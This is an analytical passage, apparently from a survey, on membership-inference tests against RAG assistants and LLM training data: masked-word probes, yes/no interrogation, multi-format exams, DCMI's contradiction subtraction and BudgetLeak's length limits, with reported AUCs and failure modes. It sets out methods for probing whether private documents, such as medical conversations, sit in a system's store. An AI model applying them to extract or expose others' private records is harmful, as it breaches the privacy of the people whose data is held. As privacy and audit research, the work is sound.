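Liu and colleagues give a real example from HealthCareMagic, a parent's message about a baby with diarrhoea and the doctor's reply, with ten words masked. The system filled all ten blanks correctly when the conversation was in the store, but got only "week" right when it was not. Some of its other answers had the right meaning, such as "diaper" for "nappy" and "fever" for "temperature", but MBA counted them as misses. This strictness helps because the writer's word choice is itself a detail of the document. S²MIA gave almost the same similarity in both cases, 0.877 with the conversation in the store and 0.883 without.

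### How well the blanks worked

On HealthCareMagic, the system correctly filled about 90% of the blanks for members and 20% for non-members. Ten independent blanks with those hit rates would give an AUC above 0.999, but the measured AUC was 0.88.

Retrieval explains about half of the gap. The search fetched only 87% of the members, and the model had to fill every blank for the others without the document. If the system correctly filled every blank for the members it found and 20% for those it missed, the average would be 90%, as reported, but the AUC could not exceed about 0.935. The rest of the gap must come from non-members whose blanks were easy to guess or from retrieved members whose blanks the model still filled incorrectly.

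On the other two collections, the search retrieved 97% and 98% of the members, but the AUC was only 0.86 and 0.90. Those collections consist of web passages and shortened Wikipedia articles, many on well-known subjects, so the model may have filled some blanks from its training.

These results are for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-3.5 performed about equally well, while Gemini 1.5 had AUCs of 0.79 to 0.84. The number of blanks mattered less. Liu and colleagues tried 5, 10, 15 and 20, and report the best for each collection. A single error affects the score a lot when there are too few blanks, but using too many forces the tester to mask easy words and leaves less text in the query to guide the search.

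### Thirty questions with yes or no answers

Unlike a blank, which requires the document's exact word, a question can test whether the system has a fact, however the system words it. Naseh and colleagues call their yes/no test the Interrogation Attack. GPT-4o reads the target document and writes 30 questions about it. It also writes a one-sentence description of the document's subject, which goes before each question, like the summary in MEntA.

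The tester also needs the right answers. A shadow model, here GPT-4o-mini, receives the document and answers the same questions. The tester then compares the system's answers with these expected ones. For *n* questions,

score = (1/*n*) × [(*H*₁ − λ*U*₁) + … + (*H*ₙ − λ*U*ₙ)]

where *H* is 1 if the system gives the expected answer and 0 otherwise, *U* is 1 if it replies that it does not know and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose λ is 0.5. A system with 24 expected answers, 2 wrong ones and 4 replies of "I don't know" scores 0.73. One with 12, 6 and 12 scores 0.20.

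A yes/no question is less informative than a good blank because a guesser is right half the time. With p1 at 0.9 and p0 at 0.5, each question adds about 0.37 nats of evidence on average when the document is a member, compared with 1.15 nats for a blank with the same p1 and p0 at 0.2. One such blank therefore provides about as much evidence as three yes/no questions. Thirty questions are equivalent to about ten of these blanks, which is within the five to twenty that MBA uses.

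A yes/no question also has to mention the detail it asks about. "Did thirty-seven patients take velartine?" includes the number, so a system that tends to say yes will get it right without the report. Only a good mix of expected yeses and noes cancels that tendency. Some questions are also too general. One of Naseh and colleagues' examples, written from a paper about a sensor for spherical robots, asks whether such robots typically have a sealed outer shell. Many models could say yes without seeing the paper. Another example asks whether certain plant compounds block a receptor at concentrations between 0.14 and 10 micromolar. That answer is much harder to know without the paper, but a model could guess it just as easily.

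In practice, p0 can fall well below one half because the test systems, like those in the MEntA experiments, had instructions to say "I don't know" when the retrieved text did not contain the answer.

Naseh and colleagues used 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members from each of three collections. The table gives the AUC, then the TPR at 1% FPR. The systems reworded every question before searching.

| Model | NFCorpus | SCIDOCS | TREC-COVID |
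|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.992 / 90% | 0.995 / 89% | 0.968 / 52% |
| Command R 7B | 0.991 / 83% | 0.994 / 91% | 0.963 / 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.966 / 51% | 0.978 / 67% | 0.927 / 29% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.984 / 62% | 0.991 / 76% | 0.954 / 26% |

Without the rewording, the AUC for Llama was slightly higher on all three collections, at 0.972, 0.979 and 0.944. The test therefore ranks documents very well on all three, but at a strict threshold it misses between 9% and 74% of the members. TREC-COVID is the hardest collection, as it was for MEntA, because some non-members score nearly as high as members.

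Changing the instructions GPT-4o followed to write the questions made little difference. In a small trial with 250 members and 250 non-members, the test succeeded 89% of the time when the instructions contained no sample questions and 91% when they did. Having GPT-4o write the questions in three rounds, to avoid repeats, brought the figure back to 89%.

Preparing the test cost $0.017 per document at January 2025 prices. More than half of that paid for writing the questions, and the rest for the description and the expected answers. The figure excludes what the system under test charges to answer 30 queries.

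### An exam in four formats

E-MIA, the test by Guan and colleagues, replaces the list of yes/no questions with a mixed exam. A language model, DeepSeek-R1 by default, first looks for five kinds of evidence in the target document. The table illustrates them with a longer version of the velartine report, which is also invented.

| Kind of evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| Precise details | Thirty-seven patients took 40 mg |
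| Names and technical terms | Velartine |
| Definitions | An "attack" is a headache of four hours or more |
| Metadata | The report follows version 2.1 of the protocol |
| Conditions and consequences | Patients who missed three doses left the trial |

The model then turns the evidence into questions in four formats, and a program grades the answers by matching text rather than judging similarity. Guan and colleagues choose the format to suit the evidence, mostly using blanks for precise details and definitions, and true/false questions for names and conditions. For metadata, they prefer multiple-choice questions with four or five options, one or two of which closely resemble the right answer.

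The final score runs from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (0.312 *A*₁ + 0.300 *A*₂ + 0.214 *A*₃ + 0.174 *A*₄)

Each *A* is the share of correct answers in one format. Guan and colleagues set the weights by measuring how well each format separated members from non-members in a separate set of documents.

| Share | Format | Weight | Chance of a correct blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A*₁ | Fill in the blank | 0.312 | Close to zero |
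| *A*₂ | Choose the two right options | 0.300 | 1 in 6 (four options) or 1 in 10 (five) |
| *A*₃ | Choose the one right option | 0.214 | 1 in 4 or 1 in 5 |
| *A*₄ | True or false | 0.174 | 1 in 2 |

The weights fall as guessing gets easier, which is consistent with the argument about likelihood ratios. With four options per question, a system that knows how many options to pick but guesses blindly would score about 19. E-MIA labels a document a member if the score is at least 62.2.

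The default exam has 28 questions, seven in each format. A system that misses only one blank and one two-answer question scores 91. Guan and colleagues found that 20 to 24 questions worked nearly as well.

The test separated members from non-members almost perfectly, with an AUC between 0.982 and 1.000 across four models and the same three collections that Naseh and colleagues used. In every case, it found at least 91% of the members at an FPR of 1% and at least 82% at 0.5%. The figures at 0.5% are rather uncertain because each collection had 1,000 non-members, so that rate corresponds to only five documents. Results were similar when other models wrote the exam and when the documents were in Chinese.

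For true/false questions, the gap between the hit rates for members and non-members reached 0.79. The hit rate for members cannot exceed 1, so the hit rate for non-members was at most 0.21, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The systems must often have answered neither true nor false, perhaps by replying that the context did not say. Some of the gap therefore seems to come from these non-answers, and it would be smaller with an assistant that always picked an answer.

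All of these figures come from the team that designed the test, so they need independent confirmation before anyone relies on them. TREC-COVID would be the best dataset for this, because E-MIA's AUC was never below 0.998 there, even though related papers caused problems for both MEntA and the Interrogation Attack. An AUC that high requires that the search find nearly every member and that hardly any non-member have a closely related document in the store.

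### Missing names in novels

Masking words can also test whether a text was in a model's training data. Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*, tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 571 works of fiction using a task they call name cloze. They took 100 passages of 40 to 60 tokens from each book, all containing one character's name and no other names. They masked the name and told the model to guess it even if it was unsure.

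The task is very hard without the book. One of the researchers tried it using only the passages and got none right. Always answering "Mary", the most common name in the set, would be right 0.6% of the time. If a model were right at that rate on books it had never seen, it would get five names out of 100 correct for fewer than one such book in 2,000.

GPT-4 restored 98% of the names in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% in the first Harry Potter book and 57% in *1984*. These scores are strong evidence that the model had memorised text from these books. Results from an older model, BERT, support the method. BERT scored close to zero on nearly every book but 13% on *Fifty Shades of Grey*, which Chang and colleagues then found in a public collection used to train BERT.

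A high score does not show which source the model learned the text from. GPT-4's accuracy correlated with the number of Google results for short extracts, at 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later books. Extracts from copyrighted novels appeared on review sites, in study guides and on pages of quotations.

A low score is even harder to interpret. GPT-4 averaged 24% on novels from before 1923 but only 3.3% on bestsellers from 1924 to 2020. It may have been trained on many of those bestsellers without memorising enough to fill in a masked name.

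### Blanks for any kind of text

News articles and exam questions often have no character names to mask. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) extends the method by masking any word that has a low probability or a low rank in the predictions of BERT, a small model. An optional filter then removes the blanks that other small models can fill.

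The researchers measured the effect of this choice in a controlled experiment. They tested GPT-3.5 on blanks from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that experts wrote and published after GPT-3.5's training data ended. They then fine-tuned the model on the questions and tested it again. The first test gives p0 and the second gives p1. The last column is the average evidence per blank, calculated from p0 and p1 as in the earlier examples.

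| How they chose the blanks | p0 | p1 | Evidence per blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT picked informative words | 39% | 89% | 0.55 nats |
| BERT found the word improbable | 17% | 90% | 1.27 nats |
| Same, after the filter | 7% | 85% | 1.89 nats |

The choice of words barely affected p1, but it cut p0 by more than four-fifths. One blank that passed the filter gave as much evidence as three to four of the words that ChatGPT picked. However, only 258 of the 448 blanks passed. As with other tests, fine-tuning makes the p1 figures unusually high.

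Results on ordinary training data were weaker. Ravichander and colleagues compared passages from popular books with passages from books published in 2023, and labelled a passage as memorised if the model restored at least two masked words. On GPT-4, they identified 75% of the passages from popular books by masking names, with a precision of 82%, and 62% by masking improbable words, with about the same precision. The two groups were equal in size, so these figures imply false positive rates of about 16% and 14%. On GPT-3.5, they identified only 12% by masking improbable words. In a family of Llama 2 models, the largest (70 billion parameters) restored about seven times as many improbable words as the smallest (7 billion).

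They also ran the test on 100 articles that the *New York Times* had listed in its lawsuit against OpenAI, with 100 later CNN articles as non-members. On GPT-4, the best unfiltered version of the test found 44% of the listed articles with a precision of 65%. On GPT-3.5, it performed close to chance. The two sets came from different outlets and periods, so even the modest GPT-4 result may partly reflect those differences.

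### Recognising the original passage

DE-COP is a multiple-choice test in which a model picks the original passage out of a set that also contains three paraphrases. It requires less memorisation because the model has to recognise the wording instead of producing it. ChatGPT and Claude 2.1 correctly answered an average of 72% of the questions about suspect books, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The 72% is not the share of books that the test identified.

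Duarte and colleagues compare this average with 35% for a modified name cloze and less than 5% for asking the models to continue a passage. This comparison overstates DE-COP's advantage, because guesses are almost never right on the other two tasks. Their AUCs are more informative, with DE-COP averaging 0.92 on five models whose probabilities were visible, compared with 0.84 for Min-K%.

One test used 50 research papers, half from before 2022 and half from 2023, to check the method on texts that were more likely to be in the training data. The AUC was 0.91 for Claude 2.1 but only 0.73 for Llama 2 70B and 0.74 for Mistral's Mixtral.

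The source of the paraphrases also matters. Claude 2.1's AUC on books was 0.95 when an earlier version of Claude had written them and 0.88 when ChatGPT had. Duarte and colleagues suggest that a model may recognise its own text slightly more easily, which would help it rule out the paraphrases.

Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, later applied DE-COP to 34 technical books from O'Reilly Media, a publisher that puts parts of each book online as a free preview and keeps the rest behind a paywall. They tested whether OpenAI's models recognised the paywalled text, for which OpenAI had no licence. For each model, they compared books published before its training cutoff with books published after it.

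On paywalled text, the AUC was 0.82 for GPT-4o, 0.56 for GPT-4o Mini and 0.54 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The GPT-4o estimate is based on only 24 books, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 0.96. On the free previews, GPT-4o's AUC was 0.64, with a confidence interval that includes 0.5. The paywalled text seems to have been more recognisable than the previews, but Rosenblat and colleagues could not reproduce a significant difference when they compared matched passages, and they treat this difference as a secondary finding.

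The paper gives two reasons why the books' dates should not explain the result for GPT-4o. First, each question compares a passage with paraphrases that contain the same facts, so a new product name, for example, appears in every option and does not show which is the original. Second, GPT-4o Mini's training data ends in the same month as GPT-4o's, yet that model shows almost no effect. The second reason is weaker, because a smaller model might be worse both at memorising books and at picking up differences between old and new writing. Two of the supposedly unseen books were also contaminated.

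All 34 books were in LibGen, an online library of pirated books, which is one way they could have entered the training data.

DE-COP also needs many passages, about 30 per book, and a tester with one short article does not have that many.

### Texts with too little to ask about

All of these tests depend on details that are hard to guess, easy to grade and present in the document. Easily guessed details raise p0, and unclear grading lowers p1 because some correct answers count as misses. "What could the two patients not smell?" has one right answer, while "Was the treatment promising?" has several defensible ones. If the model that writes the questions adds a fact from its own training, even a system that has the document may fail to answer.

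A short text contains few such details. The velartine report has 36 words and about ten facts, several of which, such as "once a day", are easy to guess. A tester who wanted 30 questions would have to ask about each fact three times, and the repeated questions would add little. Naseh and colleagues say that documents of two or three lines may not contain enough for their test. Guan and colleagues removed documents of fewer than 50 tokens before testing E-MIA, so their results don't cover texts that short.

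A longer text can have the same problem if it is generic. Suppose the hospital's store holds a two-page leaflet that tells patients to take their tablets with water, finish the course and call a doctor if they feel worse. Naseh and colleagues expect their test to perform poorly on documents like this, and Ravichander and colleagues note that such a text may contain no improbable words to mask. An assistant without the leaflet would give much the same answers as one with it, so asking more questions would not help tell them apart.

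## Comparing answers before and after a change

When the hospital's assistant retrieves four documents, at most one of them is the velartine report. The others are probably migraine papers too, and they can push the assistant towards the expected answer whether or not the store holds the report. A raw score therefore combines evidence of membership with the effect of related documents, which varies between targets. If a tester can make a change that removes the evidence of membership but leaves the effect of related documents the same, subtracting the new score from the old one cancels that effect.

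*DCMI* (differential calibration membership inference, September 2025) describes a test that makes this change in the query. The paper first measures the problem by asking a system directly whether it holds a text and recording the probability of "Yes". The probabilities for members and non-members were clearly different when the system retrieved one document per question, but overlapped heavily when it retrieved four.

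### A weighted sum of documents

DCMI's own question is "Is this: [target text] right? Answer with Yes or No." It concerns whether the text is correct, not whether the system has it. For *k* retrieved documents, DCMI models the probability of "Yes" as a weighted sum:

P(Yes | *q*) ≈ *w*₁*y*₁ + *w*₂*y*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*y*ₖ

Here *y*ᵢ is the probability of "Yes" if the model had only document *i* to read, which can be called that document's support. The weight *w*ᵢ depends on the similarity *s*ᵢ between the document and the query:

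*w*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*ₖ))

The tester then has another language model replace a few adjectives or adverbs in the target with their opposites. An altered copy of the velartine report might claim that most patients had more attacks, not fewer, and that two reported a common side effect, not an unusual one. The tester asks the same question about this copy, *q*′, and subtracts:

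score = P(Yes | *q*) − P(Yes | *q*′)

The subtraction relies on two assumptions. The first is that the weights barely change. DCMI proves that the change in any document's cosine similarity is at most about twice the relative change in the query's vector. If two new words move the vector by 2% of its length, no similarity changes by more than about 0.04. The proof assumes that the vector moves only slightly, which is plausible because the two versions of the query are about the same subject.

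Second, the change must sharply reduce a matching document's support while leaving the support from other documents about the same. The stored report contradicts the claim that most patients had more attacks, whereas a paper about another drug neither supports nor contradicts it. The designers tested this on systems that retrieved a single document, and the probability of "Yes" fell sharply for members and hardly moved for non-members.

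A press release about the trial would break the second assumption, because the altered copy would contradict it too.

The weighted sum only roughly describes a real system, which usually puts all the documents into one prompt instead of averaging separate answers. With four documents and similarities between 0 and 1, the formula gives no document a weight above 0.48, so a member's score could not reach 0.5. Yet DCMI's accuracy stayed nearly constant for thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. The tested system evidently relied on the matching document far more than the formula implies, which helps the test.

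### How subtraction can reverse a ranking

In an invented example, one target is a member and another is not. The member has a weight of 0.4, and its support falls from 0.95 to 0.25 when the tester alters the query.

| Contribution to the probability of "Yes" | Original text | Altered text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member: the matching document | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Member: three related documents | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
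| **Member: total** | **0.68** | **0.40** | **0.28** |
| **Non-member: total from four related documents** | **0.72** | **0.70** | **0.02** |

The non-member's raw score of 0.72 is higher than the member's 0.68, but the differences rank the two targets correctly, at 0.28 for the member and 0.02 for the non-member.

Subtraction can also make a score worse, because the second answer adds its own noise. If the background part of each score has variance σ² and the two backgrounds have correlation ρ, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), which is smaller than σ² only when ρ is above 0.5. At a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation falls to 45% of the original, but at 0.2 it grows by about a quarter. The altered query therefore has to stay close to the original while differing enough to contradict the stored document. DCMI worked best when it replaced 6% of the words, although its results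 varied by only about two percentage points between 4% and 12%. For the 36-word velartine report, 6% is about two words.

### Results at three levels of access

DCMI was tested with three levels of access. At the strongest level, the tester sees token probabilities and has 1,000 documents known to be in the store and 1,000 known to be outside it, and uses them to choose the threshold and the number of words to replace. At the middle level, the tester sees the probabilities but has only non-members of a similar kind. At the weakest level, the tester sees only "Yes" or "No". By the definitions used here, the first two levels are gray-box and the third is black-box.

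The best result, an AUC of 0.974 and an accuracy of 94.35%, came with the strongest access and Flan-T5 as the language model. Anderson and colleagues also got an AUC of 0.99 using Flan's probabilities, so the 0.974 is a poor guide to results on other models.

The next table gives accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members for five kinds of RAG system. LLMLingua and SC-RAG shorten the retrieved text before the model reads it. Spring adds trained vectors to the prompt, and IRCoT alternates between searching and reasoning. The systems also use different models and retrievers, so differences between rows could have several causes.

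| System | HealthCareMagic, strongest access | HealthCareMagic, yes/no only | TREC-COVID, strongest access | TREC-COVID, yes/no only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.5% | 75.0% | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| LLMLingua | 70.5% | 64.7% | 74.3% | 70.7% |
| SC-RAG | 68.0% | 67.2% | 67.0% | 61.1% |
| Spring | 68.9% | 63.6% | 69.7% | 64.6% |
| IRCoT | 84.3% | 74.8% | 82.4% | 80.3% |

Accuracy was typically one to three percentage points lower at the middle level than at the strongest. The middle level's threshold classifies about a quarter of non-members as members, so its accuracy on balanced groups cannot go much above 87.5%, however well the scores separate the two.

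DCMI's accuracy also held up better than a direct question's when the system retrieved more documents. As the number rose from two to six, the accuracy of the gray-box version of RAG-MIA fell from 66.1% to 61.8%, while DCMI's varied by less than two percentage points. This result is expected if the subtraction removes the related documents' contribution.

In one test on genetic data, the tester changed only the symbol that records which strand of DNA a sequence lies on, from minus to plus. In such a precise record, changing one character can turn an exact match into a contradiction. The AUC was 95.5%, compared with 50% for the direct question.

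### What a bare yes or no leaves out

When probabilities are unavailable, DCMI counts "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0, so the difference can only be 1, 0 or −1. The tester labels the target a member only if the answer changes from "Yes" to "No". The next table shows what is lost without probabilities, assuming the system answers "Yes" whenever its probability is above 0.5. The first and third rows repeat the earlier example.

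| Target | Probability, original | Probability, altered | Difference | Answers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.28 | Yes, No | Member |
| Member | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.40 | Yes, Yes | Non-member |
| Non-member | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.02 | Yes, Yes | Non-member |
| Non-member | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 | Yes, No | Member |

The second target has the largest drop in the table, but the test misses it because both probabilities are above 0.5. The test flags the fourth target, which has almost no drop, because its two probabilities fall on either side of 0.5.

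A system that chooses its words partly at random adds another source of error. If it answered "Yes" with exactly these probabilities, it would answer "Yes" and then "No" 41% of the time for the first target (0.68 × 0.60) and 22% of the time for the third (0.72 × 0.30), so one pair of answers would be weak evidence.

On HealthCareMagic, average accuracy across the five systems fell from about 74% with the strongest access to 69% with access to only a yes or no. On TREC-COVID, it fell from 73% to 68%. With Flan-T5, the AUC fell from as high as 0.97 to somewhat above 0.80.

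The DCMI paper also tests the yes/no version on two platforms for running RAG assistants, which the researchers loaded with HealthCareMagic conversations. On MaxKB, the accuracy was 74.2% and the AUC was 0.744. On Dify, they were only 61.9% and 0.633, so the true positive rate exceeded the false positive rate by 24 percentage points. Asking directly whether the text appeared in the context was close to guessing, with accuracies of 53.6% on MaxKB and 51.8% on Dify.

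Subtraction accounts for less than half of DCMI's advantage over that direct question. In the standard yes/no experiment on HealthCareMagic, the AUC was 0.753 for DCMI and 0.542 for the direct question, a gap of 0.21. Leaving out the altered copy lowered DCMI's AUC by only 0.07 to 0.09. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from asking whether the text is right instead of whether it is present.

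These results do not show whether DCMI could support an accusation, because its designers report AUC and accuracy but no TPR at a low FPR. The yes/no version has no threshold that could be adjusted to lower the FPR, and Nguyen and colleagues, who reran it, do not report a TPR at a low FPR either.

### Changing how long the answer can be

*BudgetLeak* (Li, He and colleagues, November 2025) keeps the question the same and changes the maximum length of the answer. The tester sends the question from a stored question-and-answer pair 14 times, with limits from 10 to 270 tokens, and measures how closely each reply matches the known answer. The measures are cosine similarity, BLEU, ROUGE and the number of character edits needed to turn one into the other.

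An assistant limited to ten tokens and asked about velartine's side effects may get no further than "In the trial, patients reported", whether or not it has the report. With a longer limit, an assistant that has the report can add the detail about coffee, while one without it may add nausea and dizziness. The match should therefore improve faster for members as the limit increases. The scores also agree more closely for members, because a reply that draws on the stored answer tends to share both its meaning and its wording. The correlation between ROUGE-1 and BLEU was 0.88 for members and 0.61 for non-members.

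One version of BudgetLeak learns these patterns from a copy of the system, which the tester builds with the same retriever, the same language model and similar documents. Another version, which needs no copy, sorts all the candidate documents into two clusters and labels the documents in the cluster with the better matches as members. The table gives the AUC, then the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

| Stored text | Language model | Trained version | Clustering version |
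|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCareMagic | Llama 3 8B | 0.997 / 42.9% | 0.978 / 18.5% |
| HealthCareMagic | Mistral 7B | 0.892 / 14.6% | 0.813 / 4.8% |
| Bing questions | Llama 3 8B | 0.980 / 11.5% | 0.983 / 2.5% |
| Bing questions | Mistral 7B | 0.953 / 17.4% | 0.914 / 0.1% |
| Natural Questions | Llama 3 8B | 0.903 / 1.6% | 0.884 / 0.1% |

The AUCs are high, but the TPRs are uncertain, because an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to one of the 1,000 non-members. The test of the clustering version also used equal numbers of members and non-members. A publisher with one article has nothing to cluster. If none of an auditor's candidates were in the store, the method would still label one of the two clusters as members.

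It is unclear how much changing the limit contributes, because the experiments do not include a single long answer scored in the same way. Measuring shared wording mattered a great deal. On HealthCareMagic with Llama, cosine similarity alone gave an AUC of 0.794 across the 14 limits, while BLEU, ROUGE-1 or character edits alone gave 0.985 to 0.987. On the Bing questions, using two limits instead of 14 lowered the AUC only from 0.980 to 0.974, but it lowered the TPR at 0.1% FPR from 11.5% to 1.1%.

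Such an answer might contain most of the same information. A token limit normally just cuts the model off, so a 30-token reply is the beginning of the 270-token one, apart from random variation.

The test by Li, He and colleagues counts as gray-box here because the tester controls the limit on answer length, though they call it black-box. Developer interfaces to language models usually offer this setting, but an assistant behind a chat window, like the hospital's, usually does not. Asking the assistant for a ten-word answer would be a different test, because the model would write a summary instead of stopping mid-sentence. The method suits stores of separate passages better than systems that combine facts from many documents into a graph.

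### Turning retrieval off

In *SMA*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) compare a system's answers with retrieval on and off to find out whether information in an answer came from the store, the model's training or neither. The other tests in this section do not try to distinguish these cases.

The tester makes many copies of a query and alters different words in each, by substituting synonyms, masking the words or swapping in look-alike characters. The tester scores the answer to each copy by its length and its similarity to the query, then uses a regression to estimate how much each word affects the score. The tester repeats this with retrieval on and with it off, and subtracts one estimate from the other for each word. If altering a word changes the answer much more when retrieval is off, the retrieved text was probably keeping the answer stable. Sun and colleagues found that 60 to 80 altered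 copies worked best, or 120 to 160 queries across the two settings.

The published rule for the last step classes a word as a non-member if the difference is at least 0.1 and also less than −0.1, which is impossible. The two limits are probably swapped.

For text, Sun and colleagues define accuracy as the cosine similarity between the text they trace to retrieval and the text the system actually retrieved. It ranged from 0.53 to 0.92 across their combinations of models, retrievers and datasets, but it does not measure how reliably the method detects a particular document. They do report ordinary membership results for a version that works on images, with an AUC of 0.82 for Qwen2.5-VL but only 0.49 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

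Switching off retrieval also removes the influence of the whole store, which is too much for a test of one document. If a hospital's system held forty other migraine papers, its answers would change with retrieval off even if it had never held the velartine report. DCMI keeps the store unchanged and changes only how well the query agrees with the target.

An auditor working with the operator could turn retrieval off, but an outsider often cannot. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some commercial platforms, such as Grok, do not let users disable it.

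### Comparing a text with its neighbours

DCMI adapts an idea from tests for training data. Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, wanted to correct for the fact that some texts are easier to predict than others. Their test compares the loss on the target *x* with the average loss on *n* slightly different versions of it:

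score = loss(*x*) − (1/*n*) × [loss(*x*₁) + … + loss(*x*ₙ)]

The tester uses BERT to make 100 neighbours of the text, each with one word replaced by another that fits. In the velartine report, "coffee" might become "tea". A model that has not trained on the report should assign the two versions about the same probability, while one that has should assign a higher probability to the version with "coffee". A strongly negative score suggests membership.

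These neighbours are meant to keep the meaning, whereas DCMI's altered copy reverses part of it. Neighbours can work without changing the meaning because training leaves a trace of the exact wording, so even a synonym can weaken the match. DCMI needs a contradiction because a retrieved document would support a good paraphrase almost as strongly as the original.

The comparison raised the AUC on Mattern and colleagues' fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 from 0.64 to 0.79 for news, from 0.60 to 0.77 for tweets and from 0.52 to 0.62 for Wikipedia. At an FPR of 1%, it still found only 8.3% of the news texts, 7.4% of the tweets and 2.3% of the Wikipedia texts. Replacing two or three words instead of one roughly halved the share of news texts it found. The test requires the model's loss, so it is gray-box.

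*Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) applies a similar comparison to image generators that learn to remove noise from pictures. It compares the loss at one noise level with the loss at nearby levels. This can distinguish a difficult member even if its raw loss is higher than an easy non-member's, as in the worked example for DCMI.

The comparison works better the more closely it shows how the same model would behave if it had not trained on the text. Mattern and colleagues also tried comparing the loss with that of a second model, trained on other texts from the same source. This raised the AUC to between 0.89 and 0.94, but the AUC was only 0.75 to 0.81 when the second model's data came from a slightly different source. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* reached a similar conclusion in October 2026 with a newer model, OLMo 2.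 When the comparison model differed only in not having trained on the texts, 13 matched pairs of texts were enough for an 80% chance of detecting the effect of training. That result applies to a collection of texts, and the evidence about any single long document was much weaker.

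## How generalisation imitates membership

A system can pass a membership test without the target document by generalising, which means producing the right output from other sources. The hit rate for non-members, p0, measures how often this happens.

### Four routes to a false positive

The hospital's assistant may answer questions about the velartine report correctly even if it does not have the report. Its language model may have learned about the trial from news coverage, or the store may hold a press release or another paper with the same facts. The answer may be easy to guess, such as how many times a day patients took the drug. The query may also contain the answer, as when a tester masks "thirty-seven" in one sentence but leaves it in the next. The table shows how each of these could lead to a false positive.

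| Route | Direct confirmation | Similarity scoring | Content probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge in the weights | "Yes" to a text that seems familiar | A fluent account of the same subject | The right number, recalled from training |
| A related document in the store | "Yes" to a near-match | Wording copied from the press release | Facts taken from the press release |
| An easy guess | "Yes" out of habit | Stock phrases such as "patients reported" | "Day" in "once a (blank)" |
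| A clue in the query | "Yes" because the pasted text is in the prompt | Wording repeated from the query | A masked word that appears elsewhere in the query |

Knowledge in the weights probably causes the most error in similarity scoring. A model trained on text about migraine trials in general can produce something close to the report, but it would need training data on this particular trial to fill in the number of patients. Nguyen and colleagues' entailment check rejects many answers that merely share the report's subject, but it accepts a correct fact recalled from training. Direct confirmation is less affected because the question concerns only the retrieved text. *DCMI* is an exception because its question is whether the text is right. A model trained on data about the trial could answer "Yes" for the original and "No" for the altered copy, so subtracting the two scores would not remove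 the error.

Related documents undermine content probing most, because a press release can supply a report's facts in quite different words. A word-for-word copy would defeat all three families.

Guessing is most harmful in direct confirmation, where a single answer decides the verdict. Across 30 questions, lucky guesses tend to average out, unless most of the expected answers are "Yes" and the model is biased towards that answer.

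Clues in the query are a particular problem for similarity scoring when the query contains half the document and the tester compares the output with the whole document. They can also affect content probing. In Naseh and colleagues' example about spherical robots, the query first mentions "a compact magnetic proximity sensor", so it would contain the answer if one of the 30 questions asked whether the sensor was magnetic.

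This ranking follows from how the tests work, and an experiment that separated the four routes might change it.

A more knowledgeable model can make a test less reliable. When the document is in the prompt, p1 is often close to its maximum, so extra knowledge mostly raises p0, which raises the false positive rate (FPR). The effect should be largest for published papers, news and books, and smallest for private records that no model has trained on.

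### Why absent papers passed the Interrogation Attack

Naseh and colleagues examined the non-members that scored highly in their yes/no test, the Interrogation Attack. They compared each one with the documents that the search had returned in its place, measuring the overlap in runs of four words and the cosine similarity of the embeddings. On TREC-COVID with Gemma 2, the membership score rose with similarity once the overlap passed about 0.2 or the cosine similarity passed about 0.9.

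These errors occurred even though the researchers had first deleted the closest copies, which they defined as documents whose TF-IDF similarity to a non-member was at least 0.95. (TF-IDF compares the words in two texts and gives more weight to rare ones.) The false positives therefore came from related papers or from copies different enough to pass the filter. A tester cannot filter somebody else's store this way, so the false positive rate could well be higher in practice.

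In one case from SCIDOCS, the search returned the same similar paper for all 30 questions. Asking more questions would not have helped, because that paper would probably have supplied those answers too.

Other false positives can occur without a related document. With nothing retrieved, Llama 3.1 correctly answered 23 of the 30 questions about one NFCorpus paper. Coin flips would get at least 23 right only 0.26% of the time, but across the experiment's 1,000 non-members from that collection, they would produce two or three such scores. The example shows that a system can score highly without the document, but not that Llama knew the answers.

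An appendix to the paper compares scores on TREC-COVID with and without retrieval. On non-members, Gemma 2 and Phi-4 scored about the same either way, while Llama scored higher with no documents than with unrelated ones. Llama also answered most questions about members without seeing the papers, and did better when retrieval supplied them. Naseh and colleagues suspect that Llama was trained on these papers or similar text, but they could not check its training data.

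Naseh and colleagues treat a score above zero as a sign that Llama answered most questions correctly. That is too generous, because the score penalises only replies of "I don't know", not wrong answers. A system that guessed "Yes" or "No" at random every time would average 0.5. Llama's higher scores without documents may therefore be partly due to it replying "I don't know" less often. In one passage they attribute the drop with unrelated documents to confusion, and in another to refusals. Refusals seem plausible, since the model had instructions to say "I don't know" if it could not find the answer.

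The analysis also covers members that scored too low. GPT-4o, which reworded the queries, occasionally turned a question into a description of one. A question about dietary advice in dental surgeries became "The text inquires whether…", which gave the system nothing to answer. In other cases, the system's model may have had the right paper in its prompt and still answered incorrectly.

### Benchmarks that tested dates and topics

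A model's familiarity with a subject can also look like membership in tests for training data, and this inflated many published results. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five gray-box tests on Pythia models, using members and non-members from a random split of the Pile. Code from GitHub was the only kind of text that gave an AUC above 0.6.

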